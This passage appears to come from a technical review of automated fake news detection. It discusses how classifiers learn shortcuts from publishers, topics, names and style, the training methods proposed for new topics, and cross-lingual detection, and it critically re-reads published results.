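Bozarth and Budak also found that all five detectors they tested on the election articles flagged credible conservative outlets more often than credible liberal ones, and four of the five flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. The detector with the best F1 (0.42), which used who shared each article instead of the text, had a false-alarm rate 40 percentage points higher for conservative outlets than for liberal ones. The style-only detector had a gap of 10 points and an F1 of 0.39, so an operator could remove most of this bias by accepting an F1 0.03 lower.

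The cause of the bias is uncertain. There were few liberal fake news sites to learn from, so the classifiers may have learned to treat conservative vocabulary as a sign of fake news. Bozarth and Budak also cite an argument that some mainstream conservative outlets repeated false stories, in which case some of these apparent false alarms would be correct.

These experiments help explain the 17-point fall that Kishi and colleagues measured between the 2019 and 2020 editions of NELA-GT. Zhou and colleagues trained on the 2018 edition and tested on each month of 2019, and accuracy showed no clear trend as the gap grew, so time alone seems to have little effect on accuracy over a year or so. The many outlets added in the 2020 edition probably account for much of the fall. The pandemic may account for some of it, and Zhou and colleagues had warned that an event of that size could change their result.

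### Shortcuts inserted on purpose

Publishers are only one source of shortcuts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested others on 16 datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 items. They distinguish intrinsic shortcuts, which the datasets already contain, from extrinsic ones, which come from rewriting the texts.

The intrinsic shortcuts were sentiment, subjective style, topic and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model). The data were arranged so that each shortcut went with opposite labels in training and testing. For example, the training set might contain negative fakes and positive real stories, and the test set the reverse. On Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when sentiment was the shortcut.

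Many of the intrinsic test sets are too small to give reliable results. They contain between 2 and 92 items, with 29 in the Pheme sentiment test. The team also reported the best of five runs. Some test sets may consist almost entirely of one class, which could explain why the control model scored 97.8% on a dataset of simple factual claims, where detectors normally barely beat guessing.

The extrinsic test is much better controlled. Llama 3 rewrote each item in two opposite ways, for example in a formal and an informal tone. The team then paired tone with truth one way for training and reversed the pairing for testing. Three annotators matched original and rewritten texts by their facts with 91.2% accuracy, so rewriting seems to have mostly preserved them.

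The remedy in *Truth over Tricks* is to have a language model rewrite every text again before both training and classification. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the 16 datasets, with and without two versions of the remedy.

| Feature paired with truth | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, paraphrased texts | DeBERTa, summarised texts | Llama 3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | – | – | 58.8 |
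| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 52.6 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 56.9 |
| Supposed age of the author | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 53.8 |

An accuracy of 6.4% is far worse than guessing, so DeBERTa must have followed the shortcut almost completely and ignored the cues behind its 80.2% accuracy on the original texts. A separate test supports this, because training on texts with inserted sentiment made DeBERTa better at judging sentiment in unrelated texts, a task it had not been trained on. Three detectors designed to resist bias did little better, scoring 7% to 17% on these features. The age pairing did little harm because Llama 3 couldn't imitate older or younger authors convincingly, and annotators could not tell the versions apart.

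The test is a deliberate worst case, because in real news a shortcut is seldom perfectly reliable during training and then perfectly reversed. Llama 3's steady scores don't show that it detects fake news well, since it was given no training articles and scored barely above chance throughout.

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but these start from accuracies near zero. With paraphrasing or summarising, DeBERTa reaches at best 45% to 57% on the features that had sharply reduced its accuracy, which is roughly chance and far below its original 80.2%. Where the added feature had done little harm, the rewriting lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by another three to five points. It also requires a call to a language model for every article, so an operator who expects no such manipulation would pay for the calls and lose a little accuracy.

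The most informative result may be on the two datasets that the team built from question-and-answer pairs. Their items are plain sentences, such as one giving the date when people last walked on the moon, and the fakes have a wrong answer in place of the right one. Without differences in publisher, tone or subject to rely on, every detector scored only slightly above 50%.

### Language models told to ignore the facts

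Even without labelled training articles, prompted language models may associate fake news with a particular way of writing. In *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025) tested four 2024 models on 92 true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 false ones that fact-checking sites had identified. The prompt instructed the models to ignore anything they knew about the events and judge only coherence, argument, sensational language, sourcing and style.

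All four models detected between 94.6% and 100% of the fakes, but most of them also labelled many true articles as fake. Llama 3.1 correctly identified more than 90% of the true articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.6%, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 fewer than 40%. More detailed instructions, with definitions and an example of each type of falsehood, helped GPT-4o slightly but lowered Llama's overall accuracy from 92.9% to 79%.

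Gambarra and colleagues describe these results as consistently low, which is too harsh for Llama's 92.9%. However, the true and false articles again come from different publishers, so Llama may have reached that score by recognising the style of Reuters and the BBC. The prompt also can't guarantee that a model ignores information from its training. The team chose the prompt's wording after trying it on six articles.

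The models were much worse at finding the false passages. In the 45 articles that mixed true and false passages, the best models marked approximately the right passages in 38% of cases. They therefore often labelled an article "fake" based on its overall features, and would be little help to a newsroom deciding which claim to check.

### Checks that cost little

Any study can test for shortcuts before it reports a score. The checks below combine the recommendations of Verma and of Zhou and colleagues.

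| Check | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Train on fields such as subject, date or post number, without the text | Accuracy well above chance |
| Word counts | Train a linear classifier and read its largest weights | It nearly matches the large model, or the weights are names and house style |
| Small sample | Train on 1% to 2% of the articles | The score is already close to the full one |
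| Duplicates | Count test articles that also occur in the training set | More than a handful |
| Unseen outlets or subjects | Keep each outlet or subject out of either training or testing | A large fall from the random split |
| Equal share of fakes | Resample the test set to match the original share | Much of the fall disappears |

Metadata that looks meaningless can still help a classifier. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) reports that a classifier using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which contain information about when it was posted, matched the best published results on Twitter16, a common rumour dataset.

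The word-count check revealed weaknesses in two more datasets. On FakeNewsNet, a logistic regression given only the titles was about 78% accurate, compared with 81% for BERT given the whole article. The words it most strongly associated with fake news were mostly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, logistic regression scored 86.9% and BERT 86.4%.

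A high score on a small sample is harder to interpret, because a task can be easy for legitimate reasons. The check shows that a simple signal exists, but the researcher still has to identify it.

These checks run quickly enough that computing time is no reason to skip them. Verma ran 20 experiments with linear classifiers in about 12 minutes on one ordinary processor, and the main DistilBERT runs took another 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics chip.

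Holding out outlets takes more care than the other checks. It requires knowing where each article came from, which ISOT doesn't record, so Verma had to split by subject instead. It also requires several splits, because RoBERTa's accuracy varied widely between them. The validation articles must also come from outlets absent from the training set, because a detector can score almost perfectly on familiar outlets and then fail on new ones.

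## New topics and training methods meant to handle them

A detector can memorise subjects as well as publishers. It learns which words, names and tones went with fake news on the topics in its training data, but those associations may be useless or wrong on a new topic. Since 2018 researchers have proposed many training methods to fix this, some that remove topic information from the detector and others that add more. Most published gains are a few points of F1, and many of the tests behind them include the supposedly new topic in the training data.

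### What changes with the topic

The most visible change between topics is in vocabulary. Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, sorted the posts in Weibo21 into nine topics and found that military posts often use words like "navy" and "army", while education posts often use "students" and "teacher". A word-count classifier trained on military posts has no useful weight for most education vocabulary.

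The emotion and writing style of fake posts also vary by topic. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection*, measured both across the same nine topics. Fake political posts expressed more disgust, and fake health posts more anger. A score for how logically a post reads helped identify fake science posts but not fake finance posts. If a detector learned from health news to treat anger as a warning sign, that rule would therefore be weaker for political news.

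Names cause a different problem, which researchers call entity bias. A person, company or place is associated with one label in the training data and with the other label later on. In *Generalizing to the Future*, a second paper from the same group, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often Weibo posts mentioning a given name were fake.

| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Fake | Posts, 2018 | Fake |
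|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

Some of these counts are very small. In the data used for training and testing, the overall share of fakes fell only from 25% to 20%, so the swings are specific to the names rather than common to the whole collection. A rule that labelled every Trump post real would have been right about 28 of the 29 earlier posts but only 48 of the 144 later ones.

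A classifier can learn to treat a person's name as evidence that an article is fake. In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 fake and 1,000 real articles. Senator Hale's name occurs in 90 of the fake articles and 10 of the real ones, because a hoax about Hale was circulating when the researchers collected the data. A naive Bayes classifier that records only whether the name occurs gives it a weight of ln(0.09 / 0.01) = 2.20 towards "fake".

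Hale then proposes a budget amendment, and a newspaper reports it accurately. The other words in the report ("said", "committee" and so on) add up to −1.20, and the name "Hale" brings the total to 1.00, which is a 73% probability of "fake". For a senator whose name was equally common in both classes, the total would have been −1.20 and the probability 23%.

### Early measurements

In 2019, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer tried to avoid topic words by describing each text with 279 features of style, grammar and psychology, which in theory should carry over from one subject to another (*Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*). They trained four kinds of classifier on each of four datasets: Kaggle's fake news collection, LIAR's true and false statements, the crowd-written news of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, and 182 articles from a BuzzFeed list. The table gives the accuracy of XGBoost, which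 was usually the best of the four when tested on the dataset it was trained on.

| Trained on | Same dataset | Kaggle | LIAR | Crowd-written | BuzzFeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.977 | – | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.352 |
| LIAR | 0.653 | 0.486 | – | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Crowd-written | 0.767 | 0.420 | 0.463 | – | 0.588 |
| BuzzFeed | 0.783 | 0.554 | 0.586 | 0.567 | – |

Across all four classifiers, accuracy averaged 75% on the dataset they were trained on and 53% on the others. Even the 0.628 on LIAR is no better than labelling every statement fake, since 63.4% of them are false. The 0.352 on BuzzFeed is so far below chance that some cues learned from Kaggle must have been associated with the opposite label there. In Kaggle's data, fake articles were harder to read and used fewer past-tense verbs than real ones, but Janicka and colleagues found no such pattern in the other three datasets.

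In one exception, a linear support vector machine trained on LIAR scored higher on Kaggle (0.785) than on LIAR itself (0.636). The other three classifiers trained on LIAR scored between 0.46 and 0.49 on Kaggle, so this result looks like luck.

In *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News*, Silva, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested training data that covers several topics unevenly. They pooled PolitiFact's political stories, GossipCop's celebrity stories and CoAID, a COVID-19 collection. A CNN of Kim's type, trained on the pool, had an F1 of 0.701 on GossipCop but only 0.608 on PolitiFact, which supplied 8% of the items. Mosallanezhad, Karami and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Domain Adaptive Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, training on one topic and testing on the other. When trained on GossipCop, a BERT model with an LSTM on top fell from 0.918 on that collection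 to 0.695 on PolitiFact. When trained on PolitiFact, it fell from 0.824 on that collection to 0.558 on GossipCop.

These experiments all change the dataset along with the subject, so they cannot show how much of the lost accuracy is due to topic. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Saikh, De and colleagues, 2020) partly separates the two. Its better network scored 83.3% on crowd-written news, but 54.3% when it was moved from there to celebrity news. When it was trained on five of the six subjects in the crowd-written collection and tested on the sixth, accuracy averaged 82.9%. An unseen subject therefore barely lowered accuracy as long as the same kind of people had written the fakes. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues had found much the same with hand-built features. "Topic shift" is therefore often a change of collection, with different writers, sources and labelling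 rules, and a method that handles only the change of subject will not recover all of the lost accuracy.

### Adversarial training

EANN (Event Adversarial Neural Network) dates from 2018 and tries to make the detector's features useless for telling one event from another. The full system also processes images, but later studies use a text-only version. A convolutional network turns the text into a row of features. One classifier predicts from these whether the item is fake, and another predicts which event or topic it belongs to. With θ_f for the parameters of the feature network, and L_fake and L_topic for the errors of the two classifiers, each training step is

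θ_f ← θ_f − η (∂L_fake/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_topic/∂θ_f)

where η is the step size and λ sets how hard to push against the topic. The topic classifier's own parameters move in the ordinary direction, so it keeps trying to recognise topics while the features move to prevent it. The minus sign comes from a "gradient reversal layer", which passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the correction on its way back.

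Training that penalises filters for revealing a story's topic would weaken one that responds to "vaccine", even if many vaccine stories in the data were hoaxes. It would keep a filter that responds to "share this before they delete it", because that phrase occurs in hoaxes on any subject.

EANN needs an event or topic label for every training item but no information about the new topic. In Nan and colleagues' test on Weibo21, it scored an F1 of 0.898, against 0.869 for a plain CNN trained on the same posts. Silva and colleagues found a bigger difference on PolitiFact, 0.791 against 0.608, and a small one on GossipCop, 0.734 against 0.701.

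Mosallanezhad and colleagues swapped the reversed gradient for reinforcement learning. Their program, REAL-FND, changes one number in the article's vector at a time, up or down by 0.01, for 20 steps. It earns a reward of

α P(correct label) − β P(correct topic)

where the probabilities come from a fake news classifier and a topic classifier that the team had trained beforehand. It also uses readers' comments and a record of who shared the story, and it needs labels for 30% of the new topic's items. With those, F1 on PolitiFact rose from 0.726 to 0.892 for a model trained mainly on GossipCop, and on GossipCop from 0.601 to 0.815 for one trained mainly on PolitiFact.

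The comparison with rival methods is less convincing. The BERT model with an LSTM received the same 30% of labels but reached only 0.711 on PolitiFact, although it had scored 0.824 when trained on PolitiFact alone. About 1,460 labelled political items should have brought it closer to 0.824, so the baseline may have been poorly trained.

### Topic gates and specialists

Silva and colleagues objected that EANN throws away something useful, because knowing how political hoaxes read helps to catch political hoaxes. Their model keeps two vectors for each item. One must allow a small network to reconstruct the item's topic, and the other must prevent it, by the same adversarial trick as in EANN. The classifier receives both. Training minimises

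L = L_pred + L_recon + 10 L_specific − 5 L_shared

where L_pred is the error on the label, L_recon the error in rebuilding the input from the two vectors, and the last two terms are the errors in recovering the topic from each vector. Nobody has to label the topics. The program finds them by linking title words and Twitter users that occur together and looking for clusters in the resulting network.

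With text alone, this model beat text-only EANN by 2.4 points of F1 on PolitiFact, 1.2 on GossipCop and 3.5 on CoAID. The main reported gain of 7.55% also relies on data about how each story spread in its first five hours. All three topics were in the training pool, so none of these figures measures performance on a new topic.

MDFEND has a set of specialists instead of a pair of vectors. BERT turns the post into word vectors W, and several text CNNs, called experts, each compute their own summary r_i of W. A small network, the gate G, decides how much each expert counts:

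a = softmax(G(e_topic, e_text))

v = Σ a_i r_i

Here e_topic is a learned vector for the post's topic, e_text is a vector for its text, and v is the input to the final classifier. If the gate gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The argument for a gate is negative transfer, in which data from one topic makes a detector worse on another. On seven of the nine topics in Nan and colleagues' results, a CNN trained only on that topic beat one trained on all nine. On health, for example, the scores were 0.905 and 0.877. Pooling the data helped only on military and finance posts. MDFEND reached an overall F1 of 0.914, ahead of EANN's 0.898 and BERT's 0.880, though the team had frozen all of BERT's layers, so BERT was not tested at full strength. On science, the smallest topic, a rival model scored 0.876 to MDFEND's 0.830.

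MDFEND must receive the topic of every post, and the topic must be one of the nine it was trained on. M3FEND, from the first of the two Zhu papers, relaxes the requirement for accurate labels. It groups the training posts of each topic into clusters and stores the centres as that topic's "memory" M_j. For a new post with vector n it computes

o_j = softmax(n W M_jᵀ / 0.01) M_j

with W here a learned matrix. Dividing by 0.01 makes the choice nearly all-or-nothing: a similarity of 0.50 beats one of 0.45 by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. So o_j is roughly the stored cluster most like the post. Comparing the post with each o_j shows how much it resembles each topic, and a political post about COVID-19 can count partly as health news. *FuDFEND* (2022) has a similar aim and feeds its gate a fuzzy topic label instead of a single one. Zhu and colleagues report that M3FEND improved detection on most topics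 and now runs in a system that handles millions of items a day. A post on a truly new subject still has to resemble some mixture of the old ones.

MERMAID goes furthest in this direction, because its gate uses the new item's content and needs no topic label. Liguori and colleagues train one specialist language model on each known topic, fine-tune each specialist on the other known topics, and then merge related ones to reduce their number. The output is a weighted vote, Σ g_k(x) p_k(fake | x), where p_k(fake | x) is specialist k's probability that text x is fake and g_k(x) is the weight the gate gives that specialist. MERMAID can also use a few labelled items from the new topic. Its weak point is the gate, which in the ten-dataset comparison seemed to send most items to a single specialist.

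### Taking the names out

ENDEF, the method in *Generalizing to the Future*, aims at entity bias directly. It trains two networks side by side. One receives the whole text and outputs a total r_P, and the other receives only the names in it and outputs r_E. Training minimises

L = L_O + 0.2 L_E

where L_O is the error of the combined prediction σ(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E) and L_E is the error of the names-only network. When training ends, the operator throws the names-only network away and uses σ(r_P). The hope is that the discarded network has soaked up whatever the names predicted, so that the detector had to learn from the rest.

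The Hale example suggests that the names-only network absorbs only part of the name bias. When fully trained, this network gives r_E = 2.20 for Hale. The evidence in the true story adds up to 1.00, so the combined output fits when 0.8 r_P + 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.00, which makes r_P = 0.70. The probability of "fake" falls from 73% to 67%, so the detector still mislabels the story. In general, the detector keeps the full weight of the name and multiplies all the other evidence by 1.25. This calculation is idealised, because real training stops early and Zhu and colleagues also delete or mask a tenth of the words or names at random, which separately weakens the effect of the names.

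ENDEF needs no information about the new topic, only a tool that recognises names. Adding it to five detectors, trained on items up to 2017 and tested on items from 2018, raised macro-F1 by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 on GossipCop. The paper attributes the smaller gain on GossipCop to its longer articles, which offer more evidence besides names. But each detector received at most 170 tokens per article, which excluded most of the extra text.

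### Choosing and reweighting the training items

A team with money to label some new stories can choose the ones likely to help most. Silva and colleagues give each unlabelled story a vector that describes its topic and multiply it by ten random vectors. The signs of the ten results form a code, which stories on similar topics tend to share. The program picks one story at random from each code, then repeats this with new random vectors until the budget runs out. When the budget covered 10% of the pool, this raised F1 over random selection by 24% on PolitiFact and 27% on CoAID, the two smaller topics. *Active Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* describes a related system for posts with images, which also selects items from the new topic for people to label.

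Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, keep all the old training items but count some of them less. ("Casual" is a misprint for "causal".) They assume that a share of the items, 60% or 70%, carries signals that hold anywhere and that the rest reflects particular events. In simplified form, the weight of an item is

w = p m / (p m + (1 − p) c)

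where p is that assumed share, m is the probability that the current model gives to the item's actual label and pattern of reposts, and c is the probability that pure noise would give. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.5, an item that the model fits well (m = 0.9) gets a weight of 0.81, and one that it fits badly (m = 0.1) gets 0.32.

This rule penalises hard items, but it's not obvious that hard items are the biased ones. In the early Weibo data, a real post about Trump was easy to classify because his name predicted the label, so the rule would give it a high weight. Any protection against such shortcuts would have to come from the pattern of reposts. The method needs that pattern and the text for every item, but it needs no data from the new topic during training.

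### Continual learning

Zhou and colleagues, in *Lifelong Evolution*, treat news as a sequence of events and update a large and a small model after each one. When an event breaks, their program picks the 10% of items least like anything in its memory, and people label them. Llama 3, the large model, gets a new block of parameters trained on those labels and on Wikipedia facts about the names in the stories, while its older blocks stay fixed. RoBERTa, the small model, trains on the same items together with Llama's written reasoning. Its loss is

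L = L_new + 1.0 L_replay + 0.4 L_distil

where L_new is the error on the new event and L_replay the error on at most 400 stored items from past events. L_distil measures how far the model's outputs on the stored items have drifted from those of its previous version. Without the last two terms, the model would tend to forget old events as it learned the new one.

The two models then provide labels for each other. When they agree on an unlabelled item and RoBERTa is at least 85% confident, the item is added to the training set with the agreed label. People label another 5%, chosen from the least certain items, and the cycle repeats. Three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy on one event from 80.2% to 88.1%. Two more rounds lowered it to 86.1%, probably because wrong labels had begun to enter the training set.

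The method needs labels for up to a fifth of each new event. Across the five events in Pheme, it averaged 84.3% accuracy, against 81.7% for MDFEND, the topic-based detector with the highest average. Its advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With 5% of the items labelled, its accuracy over all events was 79.2%, against 74.7% for M3FEND, but with 20% labelled, M3FEND was slightly ahead, at 83.1% to 82.5%. Without examples in the prompt, updating Llama's knowledge raised its accuracy on Pheme only from 44.2% to 45.3%. The gain was about four points when the prompt also contained similar labelled items.

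### Should a detector know the topic?

EANN and REAL-FND are designed to remove topic information, on the theory that only cues common to all topics can help with a new one. Silva, Nan and their colleagues argue that health hoaxes differ from political ones, so a detector without topic knowledge is weaker on every topic. The table gives scores from three papers that tested both kinds of detector. The Weibo21 scores come from Nan and colleagues' own tests. The later-year scores come from the ENDEF paper, which two of MDFEND's designers also worked on. Only the Pheme scores come from a team that designed none of the detectors in the table. The Weibo21 column gives F1, the next two columns give macro-F1 and the last gives accuracy.

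| Detector | Weibo21, same nine topics | Weibo, later year | GossipCop, later year | Pheme, a fifth of each event labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.787 | – |
| EANN (removes topic) | 0.898 | 0.716 | 0.793 | 0.807 |
| MDFEND (keeps topic) | 0.914 | 0.705 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| M3FEND (keeps topic) | – | – | – | 0.808 |

Keeping topic information works better than removing it when the detector has labelled examples of that topic. Part of that advantage may be an artefact of how the researchers collected the data. In Weibo21, 76% of the disaster posts and 27% of the finance posts are fake, so a program that used only the topic would be right 62% of the time, against 51% for one that always gave the more common label. A gate can learn those proportions, but they don't show what share of next year's disaster posts will be fake.

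MDFEND loses its advantage on the later year's news. EANN is a point ahead of it on Weibo and level with it on GossipCop, and plain BERT beats both on Weibo by more than four points. This is an imperfect test of the dispute because the researchers used the year of publication as the "topic", so MDFEND had never trained on the label given to the 2018 posts. That may explain its low score.

In *From Blind Transfer to Wise Selection*, Lu and Li attribute negative transfer to systems that combine all the old topics equally, and they propose transferring only from the closest ones. That seems sensible for news about a new disease, which resembles old health news, but it helps less with an event unlike any of the old topics.

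### Events later than the training data

The test of ENDEF on 2018 news is the most direct evidence of how it handles later news. Its average gain was 1.7 points on Weibo and 0.8 on GossipCop. These gains are small compared with the loss in an earlier experiment cited by Zhu and colleagues, in which detectors lost around 10% of their performance when researchers split the data by date instead of at random. The test was also easier than real use, because the team decided when to stop training using validation items from 2018, which would not have been available at the end of 2017.

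The same team tested ENDEF on ten months of data from its own detection system in 2021, with 30,977 real items and 774 fakes. Adding ENDEF gave each detector a relative macro-F1 gain of 0.6% to 2.6%, but slightly lowered EANN's accuracy. Business rules kept the team from publishing absolute scores, so readers can't tell whether the improved detectors performed well.

COVID-19 is a harder test because the older rumour collections contain nothing like it. Gong and colleagues trained their causal debiasing method on general rumours in English or Chinese and tested it on about 400 COVID-19 items in the other language. It had an accuracy of 75.4% on the Chinese items and 69.3% on the English ones, while the best rivals scored 63.1% and 62.1%. A program that called every item fake would have scored 63.4% and 63.0%, slightly better than those rivals. Causal debiasing beat that program by 12 points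 on the Chinese items and 6 on the English ones. The team chose the assumed share of unbiased items separately for each direction by trying several values, which requires labelled items. In the first week of a new epidemic, an operator would have no labelled items about that epidemic.

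## Detection in other languages

The COVID-19 test by Gong and colleagues changed both the language and the event, so its scores cannot show how much each change added to the difficulty. A change of language alone can make a detector useless. The effect depends on how the model turns words into numbers, and ranges from total failure for word counts to a small loss for the strongest language models.

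### What each family does with unfamiliar words

An English word-count classifier has no column for any Tamil word, so a Tamil article becomes a row of zeros. The weighted sum w·x is then zero, and the total equals the bias, b. With the invented bias of −0.5 from the earlier TF-IDF example, every Tamil article would get a 38% probability of "fake" and the label "real". If 80% of the Tamil test articles were real, the classifier would still be 80% accurate.

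A word-count classifier trained on English fails less obviously on other languages written in the Latin alphabet. An Indonesian headline may contain "Trump", "Israel" or "video", which are also in the classifier's English vocabulary. Its score then depends entirely on names and loanwords, and names are among the cues most likely to mislead when the news changes.

A CNN trained on English has no embeddings for Tamil words either. Such networks usually give all unknown words the same vector, so every window of a Tamil article looks alike and nearly every article gets the same verdict. Bilingual embeddings, which give a word and its translation similar vectors, can supply the missing vectors, but they don't correct for word order. "Secret plan" in Indonesian is "rencana rahasia", literally "plan secret". With the vectors from the earlier worked example, the filter that detected secret plots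 gives "secret plan" a response of 2.3 and the Indonesian order 0. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning for Fake News Detector in a Low-Resource Language* (2022), reduced versions of a detector that transferred knowledge from one language to another had accuracies of 52% to 56%, and the version with a CNN encoder had the lowest.

Multilingual encoders avoid the problem of missing words. The best known, mBERT (multilingual BERT) and XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa), are each pretrained on text in about 100 languages with a single vocabulary of word pieces. Because the same layers process every language, sentences with similar meanings in different languages often get similar vectors. A classification head trained on English can therefore work on Tamil, but only if the encoder places fake stories in Tamil on the same side of the head's decision boundary as fake stories in English.

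This vector space represents languages unevenly because the pretraining text contains far more of some than others. According to *Fake News Classification in Urdu* (2025), Urdu makes up only a small fraction of the training text, and multilingual models often struggle with Urdu-specific terms. To address this, the paper continues an encoder's pretraining on genuine Urdu news before fine-tuning it. How much this helped depended on the encoder.

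Large language models can read many languages, but their tokenisers split some scripts into far more tokens than others. Many tokenisers start from bytes and join the sequences that were common in their training text. The Tamil word for "news", செய்தி, takes 18 bytes in UTF-8, while the English word takes 4 and is usually a single token. If a tokeniser has learned few Tamil sequences, the same story takes more tokens and more computation to process in Tamil than in English. An encoder limited to 512 tokens would also reach its limit earlier in the article.

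### Training in the language itself

The direct solution is to collect labelled news in the target language. *Headline-Based Indonesian Political Misinformation Classification* (Yudanto, Qonita and colleagues, 2026) trained all three types of model on the same 5,132 Indonesian headlines, about half of them fake. IndoBERT is a BERT model pretrained on Indonesian text.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors on 513 test headlines | Training time |
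|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, TF-IDF | 87.5% | 64 | 0.2 seconds |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 87.1% | 66 | 0.2 seconds |
| CNN | 87.3% | 65 | 14.5 seconds |
| IndoBERT, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 50 | 104 seconds |

IndoBERT's lead was not statistically significant. The CNN performed about as well as the linear classifiers, unlike the undertrained networks in some English comparisons, probably because the team trained it with a learning rate of 0.001 for up to 15 passes through the data.

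The real headlines all came from one news site, DetikNews, and the fake ones from TurnBackHoax, a fact-checking site. Yudanto and colleagues deleted tags such as "[SALAH]" ("false") and words such as "viral" and "video", but they acknowledge that other differences in style may remain. In preliminary tests, the classifiers scored much higher on full articles, which the team took as a sign that longer texts contain more clues to the source. The fake headlines were the fact-checkers' own titles, so the classifiers may have learned how TurnBackHoax summarises a hoax.

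*From Scarcity to Capability* (Shibu, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger Bangla collection, which contains about 47,000 real and 13,000 fake articles. The best multilingual BERT scored a macro-F1 of 0.87. The team also tested a support vector machine and a fine-tuned 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual text generator. The table compares training on this collection with training on its predecessor, which had only 1,300 fake articles.

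| Model and training data | Test articles from the new collection | Separate set of 1,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, old collection | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| BLOOM, old collection | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Support vector machine, new collection | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| BLOOM, new collection | 0.89 | 0.67 |

BLOOM was three points ahead on the collection's own test articles but 24 points behind on the separate set. Both models were close to useless on the separate set after training on the old collection, since a program that called every article there real would score 0.35. Adding more fake examples helped far more than changing the model. Part of the support vector machine's rise from 0.86 to 0.91 may come from the class balance, since 46% of the separate set is fake, compared with about 22% of the main collection.

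An encoder pretrained on one language does not always outperform a multilingual one. BanglaBERT scored 0.81, six points below multilingual BERT. Noor, Anjum and colleagues (2025), in *Celestia@DravidianLangTech 2025*, found the opposite for Malayalam, a language of southern India. Malayalam-BERT had the highest F1, 0.86, among the TF-IDF classifiers, CNNs, LSTMs and pretrained encoders they compared.

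Another entry in the same 2025 contest, *KEC_AI_DATA_DRIFTERS@DravidianLangTech 2025* (Shanmugavadivel, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), reported a macro-F1 of 0.97 for a support vector machine, ahead of mBERT. In *NLP_goats@DravidianLangTech 2025* (2025), mBERT scored 0.83 and ranked eleventh. The 0.97 is so far above the other scores that it may come from a different data split, so it is weak evidence that word-count classifiers beat encoders in Malayalam.

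Detectors trained on articles in the same language can still fail on another dataset. Haroon trained XLM-R on two Urdu collections, Ax-to-Grind and Notri-Fact. When tested on articles from the collection it was trained on, it had an F1 of 0.929 on Ax-to-Grind and 0.954 on Notri-Fact, while TF-IDF classifiers scored about seven and four points lower. When XLM-R was trained on Ax-to-Grind and tested on Notri-Fact, its F1 was 0.005 because it labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. About half of the articles were fake, so its accuracy was close to 50%.

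In the opposite direction, XLM-R scored 0.771, which Haroon describes as meaningful transfer. But giving every article the label being scored would produce an F1 of 0.67 if the classes were equal in size. All the text was in Urdu, so a change of language cannot explain either drop in score.

### Transfer from English without new labels

Most languages have no collection as large as the Bangla one, so a team may instead train a detector on English and apply it directly to the other language. *MANTIS* (2026) tests a training method of the same name, which uses rewritten versions of news articles. A detector trained this way on English celebrity stories from GossipCop classified Chinese posts from Weibo21 with 61.3% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for a rival method and about 51% for always choosing the more common label.

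The detector trained on English gossip had a macro-F1 of 0.611, at least six points below both zero-shot GPT-3.5 and the BERT trained on Chinese posts, which Hu and colleagues tested on the same collection. The comparison is rough because the test items may differ, but it suggests that prompting even an old language model can work better than transferring such a detector to Chinese.

That test changed the subject as well as the language, and the subject may matter more. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises experiments on transfer among languages including English, Arabic, Chinese, Turkish and Polish. Transfer between Arabic and Chinese worked well, although the languages are unrelated, because both datasets concerned COVID-19.

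Moving a model to a new language can reduce its performance only slightly when little else changes. *Lost in Translation, Found in Spans* (2023) trained encoders on a related task, finding the passage of a social media post that makes a claim. In five languages, models trained only on English scored on average 2.1 points of F1 below models trained on all the languages. Translating the English training posts into the target language reduced the gap to 1.2 points. Finding a claim transfers more easily than judging one, since finding it does not require knowledge of which stories are false in each country.

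Researchers can also pool labelled data from many languages, so that languages with more data improve detection in those with less. In *PolyTruth*, Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) fine-tuned five multilingual models on 60,486 statements in more than 25 languages. The table gives the average F1 on false statements for two groups of languages, split by how many training statements each language had.

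| Model | Well-covered languages | Poorly covered languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| XLM | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| XLM-R | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| mT5 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| RemBERT | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

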